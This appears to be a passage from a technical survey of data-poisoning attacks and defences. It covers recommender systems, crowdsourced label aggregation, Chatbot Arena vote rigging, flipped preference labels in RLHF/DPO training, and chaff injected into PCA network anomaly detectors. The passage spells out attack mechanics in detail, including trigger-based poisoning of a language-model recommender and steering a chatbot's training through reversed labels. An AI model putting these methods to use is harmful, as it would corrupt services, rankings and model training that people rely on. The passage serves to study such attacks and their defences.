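For the black-box test, Fang and colleagues optimised their attack on a graph recommender and used it against matrix factorisation. With 1% fake users on Instant Video, it raised the hit ratio of random targets from 0.01% to 41.6%, while the random attack raised it to 41.4%. With 5% fake users, all the simple attacks did slightly better than the optimised one. On MovieLens, the optimised attack led by at most 0.3 percentage points. Fang and colleagues conclude that their attack transfers. The fake top ratings did transfer, but choosing the filler items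 carefully added almost nothing.

On Instant Video, the poison did far more harm to matrix factorisation than to the graph recommender it was designed for. These items had so few ratings that matrix factorisation rarely recommended them until the attack added fake users. On MovieLens, where films have more ratings, the poison did less harm to matrix factorisation. With 1% fake users, the hit ratio rose by 0.2 percentage points on matrix factorisation and by 0.5 on the graph recommender.

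### Influence on a random walk

In their 2020 paper, Fang and colleagues extended their selection of influential users to graph recommenders. Differentiating the equation for *p* gives the effect of the step from user *k* to item *j* on the target *t* in user *u*'s recommendations:

influence = (1 − α) × *p*ᵤ(*k*) × *M*(*j*, *t*), where *M* = [*I* − (1 − α)*Q*]⁻¹

Here *p*ᵤ(*k*) is the share of time that *u*'s walk spends at *k*, and *M*(*j*, *t*) is the expected number of times a walk starting at *j* visits the target before restarting. A rating is therefore influential if many walks use it and often go on to the target. The paper prints the formula as (1 − α) × *p*ᵤ(*j*) × *M*(*t*, *k*) because it multiplies *p* by *Q* without transposing *Q*, which reverses the direction of the steps.

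The formula accounts for a change in the probability of only one step, but removing a rating changes other probabilities too. Removing Ben's rating of Q from the five-node graph sends more walks from Ben to S, which raises S in Ana's list. The formula still counts that rating as helping S because some walks go from Q back to Ben and then to S.

Fang and colleagues suggest approximating *M* to save computation, for example by keeping only walks of at most one step. Items link only to users, so this version scores only users who have rated the target. The attack selects 400 influential users, but the average item in their Music dataset has fewer than six ratings.

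The selection helped very little. On Yelp with 1% fake users, it raised the hit ratio from 0.2663 to 0.2701. Across five attack sizes on two datasets, its hit ratio was higher than the 2018 attack's in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 1.6 percentage points, and slightly lower in the other two. The results for matrix factorisation were much the same.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network blends each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors over several layers, a process called message passing. LightGCN, a common design, weights each neighbour's vector by 1/√(*d*₁*d*₂), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two nodes' numbers of links.

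Information crosses one link per layer. In the five-node graph, a false link between the fake user and S affects the fake user's vector in the first layer, P's in the second and Ana's in the third. Multiplying the weights along each path gives the contribution of S's original vector to Ana's. The attack raises this contribution from 0.167 to 0.196 and lowers Q's from 0.167 to 0.111. The same paths carry Ana's vector to S, so the two vectors become more alike and S gets a higher predicted score. The model also trains on the false links, so they affect both the original vectors and how the model blends them.

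Huang and Li (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, tested attacks on seven recommenders, including the graph neural networks LightGCN and NGCF. The attacker has the ratings but does not know the model. Most of the attacks add 50 fake users, but the paper's own attack, SUI-Attack, also works with one.

SUI-Attack describes each real user with ten statistics, such as how far their ratings are from the average, and uses influence functions to calculate how strongly that user affects the model. A small neural network learns to predict influence from the statistics. The attack then generates statistics for a fake user whose predicted influence is high, and chooses up to 50 items to match them. Most candidate items share at least one real user with the target.

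The table shows HR@50 averaged over five random targets per dataset. The datasets are Amazon reviews of home improvement and car products, and listening records from the music site Last.fm.

| Recommender and dataset | 50 fake users, random attack | 50 fake users, best attack | One fake user, best rival attack | One fake user, SUI-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, home improvement | 2.7% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
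| LightGCN, Last.fm | 18.2% | 40.3% | 9.1% | 26.6% |
| LightGCN, car products | 14.1% | 19.1% | 4.7% | 16.2% |
| NGCF, home improvement | 9.3% | 10.2% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| NGCF, Last.fm | 38.2% | 45.1% | 14.5% | 9.2% |
| NGCF, car products | 12.4% | 14.8% | 10.4% | 8.7% |

In four of the six rows, a single fake user had more than half the effect of the best attack with 50 fake users. Huang and Li say that this holds generally. However, for LightGCN on home improvement products, they report a ratio of 43% because they compared SUI-Attack with a weaker attack. The ratio is 15% when SUI-Attack is compared with the best attack in their results.

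These figures are hard to interpret because Huang and Li report no hit ratios from before the attack. A fake account that has almost no effect should leave a target's hit ratio near its clean level, yet the six rival attacks on LightGCN with Last.fm data produced hit ratios from 1% to 9.1% with one account each. Some of that spread may come from differences between training runs. With only five targets, one already popular item could also account for much of an average. The results make it plausible that one well-placed account can matter on small, sparse datasets, but they don't establish how much it raises the hit ratio.

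### The order of clicks

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next choice from the earlier ones, so its predictions depend on the order of choices, unlike those of matrix factorisation. The simplest version counts which items people choose immediately after each item. Suppose that after looking at a tent, 60 shoppers went on to a sleeping bag, 30 to a stove and 10 to a map. If 40 fake users look at the tent and then a lantern, the lantern accounts for 40 of the 140 next choices and moves into second place. If they had looked at the lantern first and then the tent, the lantern would not appear in the tent's list.

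Neural versions learn such patterns over longer histories. The attacker has to choose a whole sequence of clicks, and the value of each click depends on those around it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to write such sequences. The program used influence functions to estimate each sequence's effect on the recommendations, which avoided retraining the model after every attempt. Unlike in the S-attack, the influence functions score the false data directly.

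Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, object that this attack, LOKI, needs unrealistic access to all users' histories. Their attacker sees the public histories of some users, can query the recommender without knowing how it works, and adds about 1% as many fake users as there are real ones. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the public histories and uses that model to solve the two-level problem.

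They identify a conflict in earlier attacks of this kind. A common attack loss for one user is

−log [ e^(score of target) ÷ Σ e^(score of item) ]

with the sum over all items. The attacker can lower it by raising the target's score or by lowering everyone else's, including that of the item the user actually wants. The recommender then becomes less accurate, and its operator may notice. The new attack, DDSP, promotes the target and the user's real next choice together, and it pushes the target's vector away from those of unrelated items.

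DDSP is also designed to make the fake histories more varied. A surrogate model trained to favour the target tends to insert it repeatedly into a fake history, which looks suspicious and leaves less room for other items to link it with. DDSP therefore generates several candidates for each next click and picks one by weighing its relevance against its difference from the items already in the history. Zhao and colleagues report that DDSP promoted targets more effectively than earlier attacks on two recommenders and three datasets, and reduced accuracy the least. It did less well in a later test on a different kind of recommender.

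### Reviews, descriptions and item codes

Recommenders that use language models learn from text as well as from ratings and clicks. Some use reviews to infer what people like about a product. Others use item descriptions, or put a user's history in a prompt and ask the model for a suggestion. Generative recommenders represent each item by a short code and generate the next item's code one token at a time, as a chatbot generates text. Another model creates the codes from item information, so similar products can have similar codes. In one dataset, the codes for a digital caliper and a digital angle gauge start with the same token.

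An attacker can write false reviews under fake accounts, and a seller usually writes the product's description. If the codes depend on that description, the seller may be able to influence them too.

The first attacks to add fake reviews to fake ratings produced poor text. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues describe the reviews from their earlier attack, which used the language model GPT-2, as repetitive, inaccurate and sometimes illogical. That attack also needed all the service's data, while its successor, RAGAN, needs only part of it and public product information such as titles and pictures.

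RAGAN has three components. The first generates ratings, then has a larger model write a review to justify each one, with retrieved examples as a guide and a further step to adjust the style. The second is a surrogate recommender that reads reviews, and the third is a detector trained to tell fake profiles from real ones. The attack adjusts the profiles to minimise

λ × (loss on the surrogate) + (1 − λ) × (loss against the detector)

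A larger λ puts more weight on promoting the target and less on avoiding detection. Yang and colleagues report that RAGAN beat earlier attacks at both across several datasets. They also expect persuasive reviews to influence readers. A hit ratio on stored data cannot measure that influence, so such tests may understate how much fake reviews help a seller.

### Promoting an item after a trigger

In *AlignPoison* (October 2026), Zhang, Duan and colleagues studied an attack on generative recommenders that uses no false text. The attacker can add fake histories and query the recommender, but cannot change item descriptions or codes. The attacker wants the service to recommend a target item after one particular popular item, the trigger, so that the target takes some of the trigger's audience. Earlier attacks mostly tried to promote the target to everyone.

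Zhang and colleagues mainly attacked a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to produce item codes. They used data on Amazon's industrial and office products and on short videos from MicroLens-100K. For histories ending with the trigger, they measured how many percentage points the attack added to the share of top-10 lists containing the target. Attack sizes are shares of all histories, including the fake ones.

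Nearly all of the attack's effect came from linking the trigger to the target. In a first test, 1% of histories were fake, each made up of random items followed by the target. This added 0.1 points for industrial products, nothing for office products and 1.3 points for videos. Putting the trigger just before the target raised the gains to 43.3, 33.5 and 9.8 points, respectively.

AlignPoison also chooses the items that come before the trigger. It queries the recommender to find short histories after which it already tends to recommend the trigger, and prioritizes those made up of frequently recommended items. The table compares this method with other ways of choosing the earlier items. Every fake history still ends with the trigger and the target.

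| Dataset and attack size | Random items | Popular items | DDSP, adapted | AlignPoison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial, 0.5% | 19.9 | 22.7 | 20.5 | 36.7 |
| Industrial, 1% | 43.3 | 24.0 | 43.9 | 52.4 |
| Office, 0.5% | 15.0 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 21.5 |
| Office, 1% | 33.5 | 5.0 | 11.9 | 33.9 |
| Videos, 0.5% | 11.3 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 23.2 |
| Videos, 1% | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 23.0 |

AlignPoison led in every row, but with 1% fake histories on office products its lead over random items was only 0.4 points. The gain from popular items on office products fell from 11.5 to 5.0 when the number of fake histories doubled. Doubling should not weaken an attack, so differences of a few points may mean little. The adapted DDSP did no better than random items in most rows, although Zhao and colleagues designed it for another type of recommender and without a trigger.

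In a test on office products that counted only the top three places, choosing earlier items by popularity alone added 4.8 points, less than the 10.0 from choosing them at random. Choosing them by how readily the trigger followed added 11.2, and AlignPoison, which combines this measure with popularity, added 16.6.

In one case with industrial products, a user's history consisted of cutting oil, an angle gauge and a digital caliper, which was the trigger. The clean model did not include the target, a metal hose clamp, in its first 50 suggestions. After training with 0.5% fake histories, the model ranked the clamp first.

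These gains count only histories that end with the trigger, so they are not comparable with the hit ratios above. If 2% of users have just chosen the trigger, a gain of 50 points affects 1% of all users. Targeting so few histories also helps explain the size of the gains. If one real history in 500 ends with the trigger, and 1% of all histories are fake and lead from the trigger to the target, the fake histories outnumber those real ones by about five to one. Accuracy on other histories barely changed for the two product datasets and dropped slightly for the videos, so monitoring overall accuracy would again reveal little.

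Limiting queries would not help much either. On the video data, with 0.5% fake histories, the full search gave a gain of 23.2 points, 100 queries gave 22.5, and 20 queries gave 18.4. AlignPoison also outperformed competing attacks when Zhang and colleagues replaced the victim with a different small language model.

### Federated recommenders

Federated recommenders train partly on users' devices, so an attacker who controls some of these devices can directly alter the updates they send, without finding ratings that would produce them. In each round, the attacker also receives the current item vectors, which an attacker who could only submit false ratings would have to estimate.

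Yan, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, used this access to promote a target item to one group, such as older people who have bought certain medicines. Earlier attacks on federated recommenders raised the target item's exposure among other users too. Spattack builds imitation user vectors for the chosen group and for everyone else, then sends updates that move the item's vector towards the first set and away from the second. Yan and colleagues report a strong effect on the chosen group and little effect on other users, even when the attacker controls only 0.1% of users.

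## Simulated attacks on crowdsourced labels

Truth discovery gives more weight to workers whose answers usually match everyone else's, so a false account gains influence by answering honestly most of the time. Researchers test such attacks by adding false workers to a stored dataset and recomputing the answers, much as they test attacks on recommenders.

### Majority votes and the Dawid-Skene model

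A majority vote counts all workers equally, whatever their track record, so each false account adds one vote. If four workers label a photograph "wolf" and one labels it "dog", an attacker needs four accounts to change the result to "dog".

The best-known alternative for categories is a model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. It describes each worker with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the worker gives each answer for each right answer. One worker might recognise 95% of wolves but mistake 30% of dogs for wolves. The method takes each label's share of the votes as a first guess at its probability, estimates every worker's matrix by comparing their answers with those guesses, and then recalculates the probabilities:

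P(label *k*) ∝ (share of items with label *k*) × Π P(worker's answer, given label *k*)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π is the product over the workers who labelled the item. The last two steps then repeat until the results converge.

If wolves and dogs are equally common and each worker is equally accurate on both, an answer from a worker who is right 95% of the time multiplies the odds of that label by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and an answer from one who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the earlier example, three 60% workers said wolf and two 95% workers said dog. Weighting the votes by accuracy gave dog a narrow win, 1.9 to 1.8, but under Dawid-Skene the odds for dog are 19² ÷ 1.5³, or about 107 to 1.

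A good record therefore gives an attacker much more influence over the labels. Suppose two accounts each label 95 of 100 photographs correctly and agree on a false label for each of the other five. Five honest workers, each right 70% of the time, all label one of those five photographs correctly. Their answers multiply the odds of the right label by (7/3)⁵, or about 69, while the two false answers multiply the odds of the wrong label by 19², or 361. The wrong label wins by about 5 to 1, although it would have lost a majority vote by five to two. The method then counts the false answers as correct, so its estimate of the accounts' accuracy rises above 95%.

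An account that lied about every photograph would be much less effective. If enough honest workers labelled the same photographs, the account's confusion matrix would show that its "wolf" nearly always means dog, and the method would use its answers as good evidence for the opposite label.

Most early attacks on truth discovery dealt with categorical answers. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), that work did not consider defences the operator might use. Fang, Sun and colleagues instead studied numerical answers, such as temperatures or ratings of how much emotion a text expresses.

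### How a liar earns trust

One of the methods they attacked is CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". It alternates between two formulas:

estimate for an item = Σ (worker's weight × worker's answer) ÷ Σ worker's weight

worker's weight = ln (total squared error of all workers ÷ total squared error of this worker)

The sums in the first formula run over the workers who answered that item. In the second, each worker's error is the total distance between their answers and the current estimates, over the items they answered. CRH starts with equal weights, so its first estimate is a plain mean.

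In a small example, four honest workers and one liar each answer ten items. Two of the honest workers are always 1 too high and the other two always 1 too low. The liar gives the exact answer on nine items and is 3 too high on the tenth. If CRH could measure errors from the truth, each honest worker would have a total squared error of 10 and the liar 9, for a total of 49 across the five workers. The honest workers would then each get a weight of ln(49/10) = 1.59 and the liar ln(49/9) = 1.69. The estimate for the tenth item would be 0.63 too high, compared with 0.60 for a plain mean.

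That is a small gain, but CRH doesn't have the true values, so it measures errors from its own estimates, which the false answer has already shifted. The first estimate for the tenth item is 0.6 too high, so the false answer appears to be off by 2.4 instead of 3, and the workers who answer high appear more accurate than those who answer low. The next estimate is 0.83 too high, which makes the false answer appear even more accurate. The estimate settles at 1.11 too high, nearly twice the error of the plain mean. The estimates for the other nine items also end up about 0.36 too high, although the worker who gave the false answer answered those items exactly, because CRH gives far more weight to the two workers who answer high than to the two who answer low.

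A bigger lie does less damage.

| Size of the lie | Error of the plain mean | CRH, one update with errors measured from the truth | CRH, after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

CRH protects well against an account that submits wildly false values, but an account that submits moderately false ones does more harm under CRH than under a plain mean. An attacker therefore has to find errors large enough to shift the result but small enough that CRH still gives the account a high weight.

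### An optimised attack on numerical answers

Fang and colleagues treated this as a two-level problem in which the attacker tries to maximise the average squared change in the estimates for a set of target items. The attack first computes the estimates without any false workers. It then runs CRH with some initial false answers, moves each false answer a step along the gradient, and repeats until the answers settle. It keeps every false answer between the lowest and highest honest answers for that item, so that none stands out as an outlier.

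The gradient is simple because it treats the weights as fixed. A change of one point in a false answer then moves the estimate by

false worker's weight ÷ total weight of everyone who answered the item

The change also alters the weights, but the attack accounts for this only when it reruns CRH. Earlier attacks on matrix factorisation made a similar simplification by holding honest users' vectors constant.

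Fang and colleagues tested the attack on one artificial dataset and two real ones, Emotion and Weather. In Emotion, workers rated the strength of an emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. In Weather, the "workers" are sources of temperature forecasts for 88 American cities, collected from three websites.

| Dataset | Workers | Items | Answers | Target items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 400 |
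| Emotion | 38 | 700 | 7,000 | 60 |
| Weather | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 | 100 |

In the main test, the attacker has full knowledge of the method and all the honest answers. On Emotion, when 10% of all workers were malicious, the squared error under CRH was 93.69. Its square root is about 9.7 points, or roughly 5% of the −100 to 100 scale. The error measures how far the estimates moved from their values before the attack, so it does not show how much further they ended up from the right answers.

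A shift of 9.7 points is still large for so few false answers. Ten honest workers rated each text. By the paper's attack-size formula, an attacker with 10% of the workers adds four accounts in total and one false answer per target. To move a plain mean of eleven answers by 9.7 points, the false answer would have to be about 106 points from the honest average.

The attack did more damage than two simple attacks, one in which malicious workers gave random answers within the range of honest answers and one in which they always gave the highest honest answer. It also did more damage than both against the Gaussian truth model, which describes each worker's reliability with a variance instead of a weight.

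In a test where 20% of workers were malicious, the malicious workers received higher weights than the honest ones. Fang and colleagues explain that the attack stops targeting items whose estimates it has little chance of moving. The malicious workers then agree with the majority on those items, which earns them trust and makes their false answers on other items more effective. The liar in the small example uses the same strategy. But the gradient Fang and colleagues describe always pushes an estimate further in the direction it has already moved, so it is unclear what would make the attack stop targeting an item.

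The CRH formula may also explain the high weights. It adds up a worker's errors without dividing by the number of answers, so workers who answer fewer questions get more weight. An average honest worker on Emotion rated 184 texts. If the false workers answered only the targets, as the description of the attack implies, they gave about 13 answers each in this test. With the same average error per answer, a worker with 13 answers gets a weight about 2.7 higher than one with 184. For comparison, 38 workers with identical total errors would each have a weight of 3.6. An operator could remove this advantage by using average errors instead of totals.

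In the partial-knowledge test, the attacker saw only some of the honest answers to the target items. The attack did more damage as the attacker saw more of these answers, and in most cases it did more damage than the simple attacks. To estimate the result without an attack, the attacker averaged the estimates from 500 random samples drawn with replacement from the visible answers. This improved the attack only slightly, as one would expect, since the average of many resamples is usually close to the estimate from the original sample.

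### Medians and the removal of influential workers

Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences. The first sorts the answers to each item from lowest to highest, splits them into four or five groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages as the estimate. Sorting puts extreme answers in the outer groups, where they have little effect on the median. In the small example with five groups of one worker, the answers to the tenth item are off by −1, −1, 1, 1 and 3, so the estimate is 1 too high. It would still be 1 too high if the liar were off by 1,000, but against the moderate lie the median is hardly better than CRH.

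The second defence leaves out each worker in turn and measures how much the estimates change. It then removes the workers with the most influence and runs CRH on the rest. The operator has to know that an attack is under way and how many workers are malicious, though not which items they are targeting. Without an attack, it would remove honest workers, including anyone who is right when most of the crowd is wrong.

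Both defences reduced the errors, and removal worked better. Fang and colleagues caution that the comparison is unequal because removal relies on extra knowledge. With 30% malicious workers on Weather, the median defence still left a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to about 3.8 degrees. The tests used false answers optimised against the undefended methods, so they did not measure how well the defences would work against an attacker who knew about them. The theorems on honest majorities cover such attackers, but only under stricter assumptions about how honest workers behave.

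### Hidden test questions

Companies that pay for labels often mix in test questions whose answers they already know, and drop workers who get too many wrong. This catches people who guess or lie at random. It does little against someone who lies only about a few particular items, because the company has no answer key for those.

Test questions can also become recognisable. They take effort to prepare, so a company has relatively few of them and shows each one to many workers. Suppose a job has 10,000 ordinary questions and 50 test questions, and each worker gets 45 ordinary questions and 5 test questions at random. Two workers who compare their questions will share 0.2 ordinary questions and 0.5 test questions on average, so about 71% of the shared questions will be tests. If twenty workers compare, about 94% of the questions that at least three of them have seen will be tests.

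A group that pools its questions in this way can answer the test questions carefully and lie about everything else. The operator can respond by writing more test questions or replacing them more often, but it then pays for more answers it already knows.

### Votes that rank chatbots

Traffic maps and the Community Notes on X also combine reports from strangers, as do the leaderboards that rank chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

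P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where *a* and *b* are the two models' scores. The site chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Unlike Dawid-Skene and CRH, this model gives no extra weight to reliable voters, so an attacker has no need to build up a record. The obstacle is anonymity, since voters learn which models they have compared only after voting.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that for most of the 22 models they tested, simple text classifiers could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from that model. They then used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who recognizes the target model with 95% accuracy and votes only when it seems to be present. The table shows how much work some of the changes in rank took.

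| Move by the target model | Votes cast | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st place | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th place | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st place | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th place | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many prompts because each of the roughly 130 models appears in only about one comparison in 65. Counting only the votes makes the attack seem to take much less effort than it does.

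Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that attackers can also use comparisons that don't include the target model. Chatbot Arena fits all the scores together, so a vote against the model just above the target can help the target too. They simulated 20,000 rigged votes on similar data, at first assuming the attacker knew the models' identities. Voting only for the target raised it by about four places on average, while using every comparison raised it by about ten. In one test, the target rose by five or six places even though it never appeared in the rigged comparisons.

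Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, so their 20,000 votes correspond to the right-hand column of the table. Their statement that hundreds of votes can improve a model's rank therefore matches the table's figures less closely than it seems to. In several of their tests, the target also started in 92nd place, where moving up ten places is probably easier than moving up one place near the top.

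*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, used a public set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models and likewise assumed that the attacker could identify the models. The attacker could often raise a model two or three places with fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. With up to 10,000 votes, the largest rise was 20 places, and 23 models could gain more than ten.

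Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. At 2%, an attacker would need about 34,000 votes on a leaderboard with 1.7 million, in the same range as the prompt counts for one-place moves at the top of the table above. LMArena's main text leaderboard now has more than 5 million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000. Smaller leaderboards, such as coding and search, have about as many votes as the test dataset and would be much easier to manipulate.

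An attacker can raise a model's rank while voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated people who always vote for the better answer but submit prompts only in a language that the model they want to promote handles unusually well. This raised some models by up to 15 places, including one that moved from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian. A developer can also submit other models that the target usually beats and its rivals usually lose to, which helps the target relative to those rivals. Adding ten copies of the model that helped most raised the target by up to 15 places, and combining copies with chosen prompts raised one model by 45.

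### Why a few votes matter so much

A vote changes a Bradley-Terry score in proportion to how surprising its result is. If a model has a 95% chance of beating its opponent, a loss lowers its score about 19 times as much as a win raises it, because the changes are proportional to 0.95 and 0.05.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used influence functions to find the votes that most affect a ranking. They estimated how each vote affected the gap between two neighbouring models, removed the votes that contributed most to the higher-ranked model's lead, and refitted the scores to check whether the order changed. This check matters because influence estimates can be far from the actual effect, as the tests of group removals showed.

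In a Chatbot Arena dataset with 57,477 votes, removing two was enough to change the top model. In those two votes, the runner-up, a version of GPT-4, had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable, and changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. An attacker cannot delete other people's votes, so these removals test how fragile a ranking is, but they show how few votes can reverse the order of two nearly equal models.

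An operator could discard surprising votes, but would also lose some honest ones. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted a predicted win probability above 70%, their attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that a statistical test could catch attackers who voted at random in comparisons without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking in those comparisons. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but it also misinformed everyone else.

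Raising the attacker's costs may be more effective. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that attacking a site without defences would cost about $440, nearly all of it for building the classifier. If the site rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would have to prepare a new one each time for about $2.20, and the 206,000 prompts needed to move a model from fifth to first place would cost about $450,000. This defence would not help against a developer that can recognise its own model's answers by a hidden watermark.

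Chatbot Arena already had some protection against bots, and it worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues to add more, including logins. It stated in their paper that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. None of the simulations had to get past all of the site's defences, so they probably understate what a real attack would cost.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest countering copied models by giving more weight to wins by models that rank near the top. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81. To counter chosen prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight.

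### Preference labels that train language models

Developers also use comparisons of this kind to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices, often with the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Unlike a false vote on a leaderboard, which affects only the chatbot's reputation, a false label in this training data can affect its behaviour.

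*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) analyses an attacker who reverses some of the labels. For a single comparison, the DPO loss is

−log σ(*o* × β × *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *o* is 1 if the label favours the first answer and −1 if it favours the second, and β is a constant. The quantity *h* measures how much training has raised the model's preference for the first answer over the second. In a log-linear model, *h* is a weighted sum of the differences between the two answers' features, plus a constant. If ψ stands for those differences, the slope of the loss is −βσ(−β*h*)ψ when *o* is 1 and βσ(β*h*)ψ when *o* is −1. Since σ(β*h*) and σ(−β*h*) always add up to 1, reversing the label from 1 to −1 changes the slope by exactly

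βψ

whatever the model's current parameters are. This makes the two-level problem much easier. An attacker who wants training to end at particular parameters can calculate the slope there and look for a set of labels whose reversals bring it to zero, without retraining the model for every candidate set.

The number of labels an attacker must reverse or add depends on how strongly the honest labels agree. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers and 80 prefer the first. With β and ψ both equal to 1 and no penalty on the parameters, DPO converges to σ(*h*) = 0.8. The attacker has to reverse 30 labels or add 60 false ones to make the model indifferent, and reverse 60 or add 300 to turn the preference around, so that σ(*h*) = 0.2.

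An outsider can often attack only by adding labels. Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attacks that add comparisons to RLHF and DPO data. According to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), they proved that misleading RLHF in this way may take a large poisoned set. The 2026 paper proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of reversed labels, including ones that an attacker has chosen.

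These results do not directly give the number of labels an attacker would need to reverse to poison a working chatbot. Nika and colleagues assumed linear or log-linear models and wrote that it was unclear whether their attacks would be feasible in general. In a neural network, the effect of reversing a label usually changes as the parameters change, so an attacker cannot simply add up fixed shifts. A network also applies what it learns from one comparison to other prompts, which could make a false label more or less harmful than in the example with 100 people.

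## Simulated attacks on anomaly detectors

Someone who poisons an anomaly detector usually wants one particular intrusion to go undetected later. The detector raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold, so the attacker only has to get the intrusion's score below that threshold, and lowering it further gains nothing. Operators retrain detectors regularly and usually leave out data that raised an alarm, so each batch of poison must look normal to a detector that earlier batches have already changed. The recommender simulations don't have this difficulty because they train only once, on all the false data.

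### How chaff turns a main direction

A detector based on principal components raises an alarm when a measurement lies too far from the main directions in which traffic varies. Suppose a network has two links, A and B, whose traffic rises and falls together by equal amounts, up to 10 units above or below average. The main direction is then the line on which both links are equally far from their averages. An attacker plans to flood link B with 12 extra units of traffic. This moves the measurement off the line by

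12 ÷ √2 = 8.5 units

With a threshold of 6 units, the detector raises an alarm.

During the training week, the attacker sends chaff over link B, from nothing when the link is quietest to 20 units when it is busiest. Link B's traffic now swings twice as far as link A's, and the main direction turns towards link B. If the chaff continues during the flood and the threshold stays the same, the distance falls to

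12 ÷ √5 = 5.4 units

and the flood passes.

The timing of the chaff matters more than its volume, because principal components depend on variance. Adding one unit in every time slot raises the link's average traffic but leaves its variance unchanged. Adding 10 units in one randomly chosen slot out of ten raises the average by the same amount but also increases the variance by 9. *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks* (2018) explains that an outlier's influence on the principal components grows with the square of its distance from the average, so a measurement ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much.

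### Poisoning a backbone network's detector

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested such chaff on traffic records from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 sites. The records cover 54 links, counting each direction separately and including those on which traffic enters and leaves the network. Measurements are five-minute averages, so there are 2,016 a week. The detector keeps four main directions. The attacker has taken over one site and wants to send a denial-of-service flood, which overwhelms a victim with traffic, through the network to another site.

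With four directions, the attacker can replace the fourth with the chosen route, rather than only turn a direction slightly, if the chaff along that route varies more than the traffic behind the fourth direction. A flood along the route then leaves almost no remainder.

In a longer paper, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, compared attackers with three levels of knowledge. An uninformed attacker knows nothing about the traffic and sends a fixed amount of chaff at random times. A locally informed attacker sees the current traffic on the link where the chaff enters, and adds

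chaff = (current traffic − average traffic)^θ

whenever traffic is above average. If θ is 1.5, traffic 4 units above average attracts 8 units of chaff, and traffic 16 units above average attracts 64. A globally informed attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. This attacker faces a two-level problem, which is to find the chaff, within a limit on its total, that lets the largest possible flood past the retrained detector. Rubinstein and colleagues consider such knowledge unrealistic and included it to see how far these attacks could go.

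In the 2008 tests, the detector missed 4% of floods before any poisoning. The locally informed attacker doubled that share with one week of chaff that added an average of 4% to the traffic along the route. Adding 10% raised the share to 24%. Chaff added at random times was less effective. Even after the larger attack, the detector caught about three floods in four, so an attacker with only one chance would probably fail.

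A patient attacker can do better by starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the "Boiling Frog" attack. Before each weekly retraining, the operator removes measurements that raised alarms, so a sudden burst of chaff may never reach the training data. Smaller amounts do get in, and they turn the main directions far enough for the next detector to accept slightly more. Kloft and Laskov analysed the same process with a moving centre instead of a direction. When the volume grew by 5% a week for three weeks, to about 16% above the starting level, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection.

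In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster rates greatly increased missed detections within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice.

The detector had weaknesses even without an attacker. Nelson found that it was consistently easy to evade on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles. *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* (Ringberg, Soule and colleagues, 2007) had already shown that such detectors are difficult to tune in practice. Rubinstein and colleagues report that keeping more main directions gave no useful protection against their attacks.

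### A more robust measure of spread

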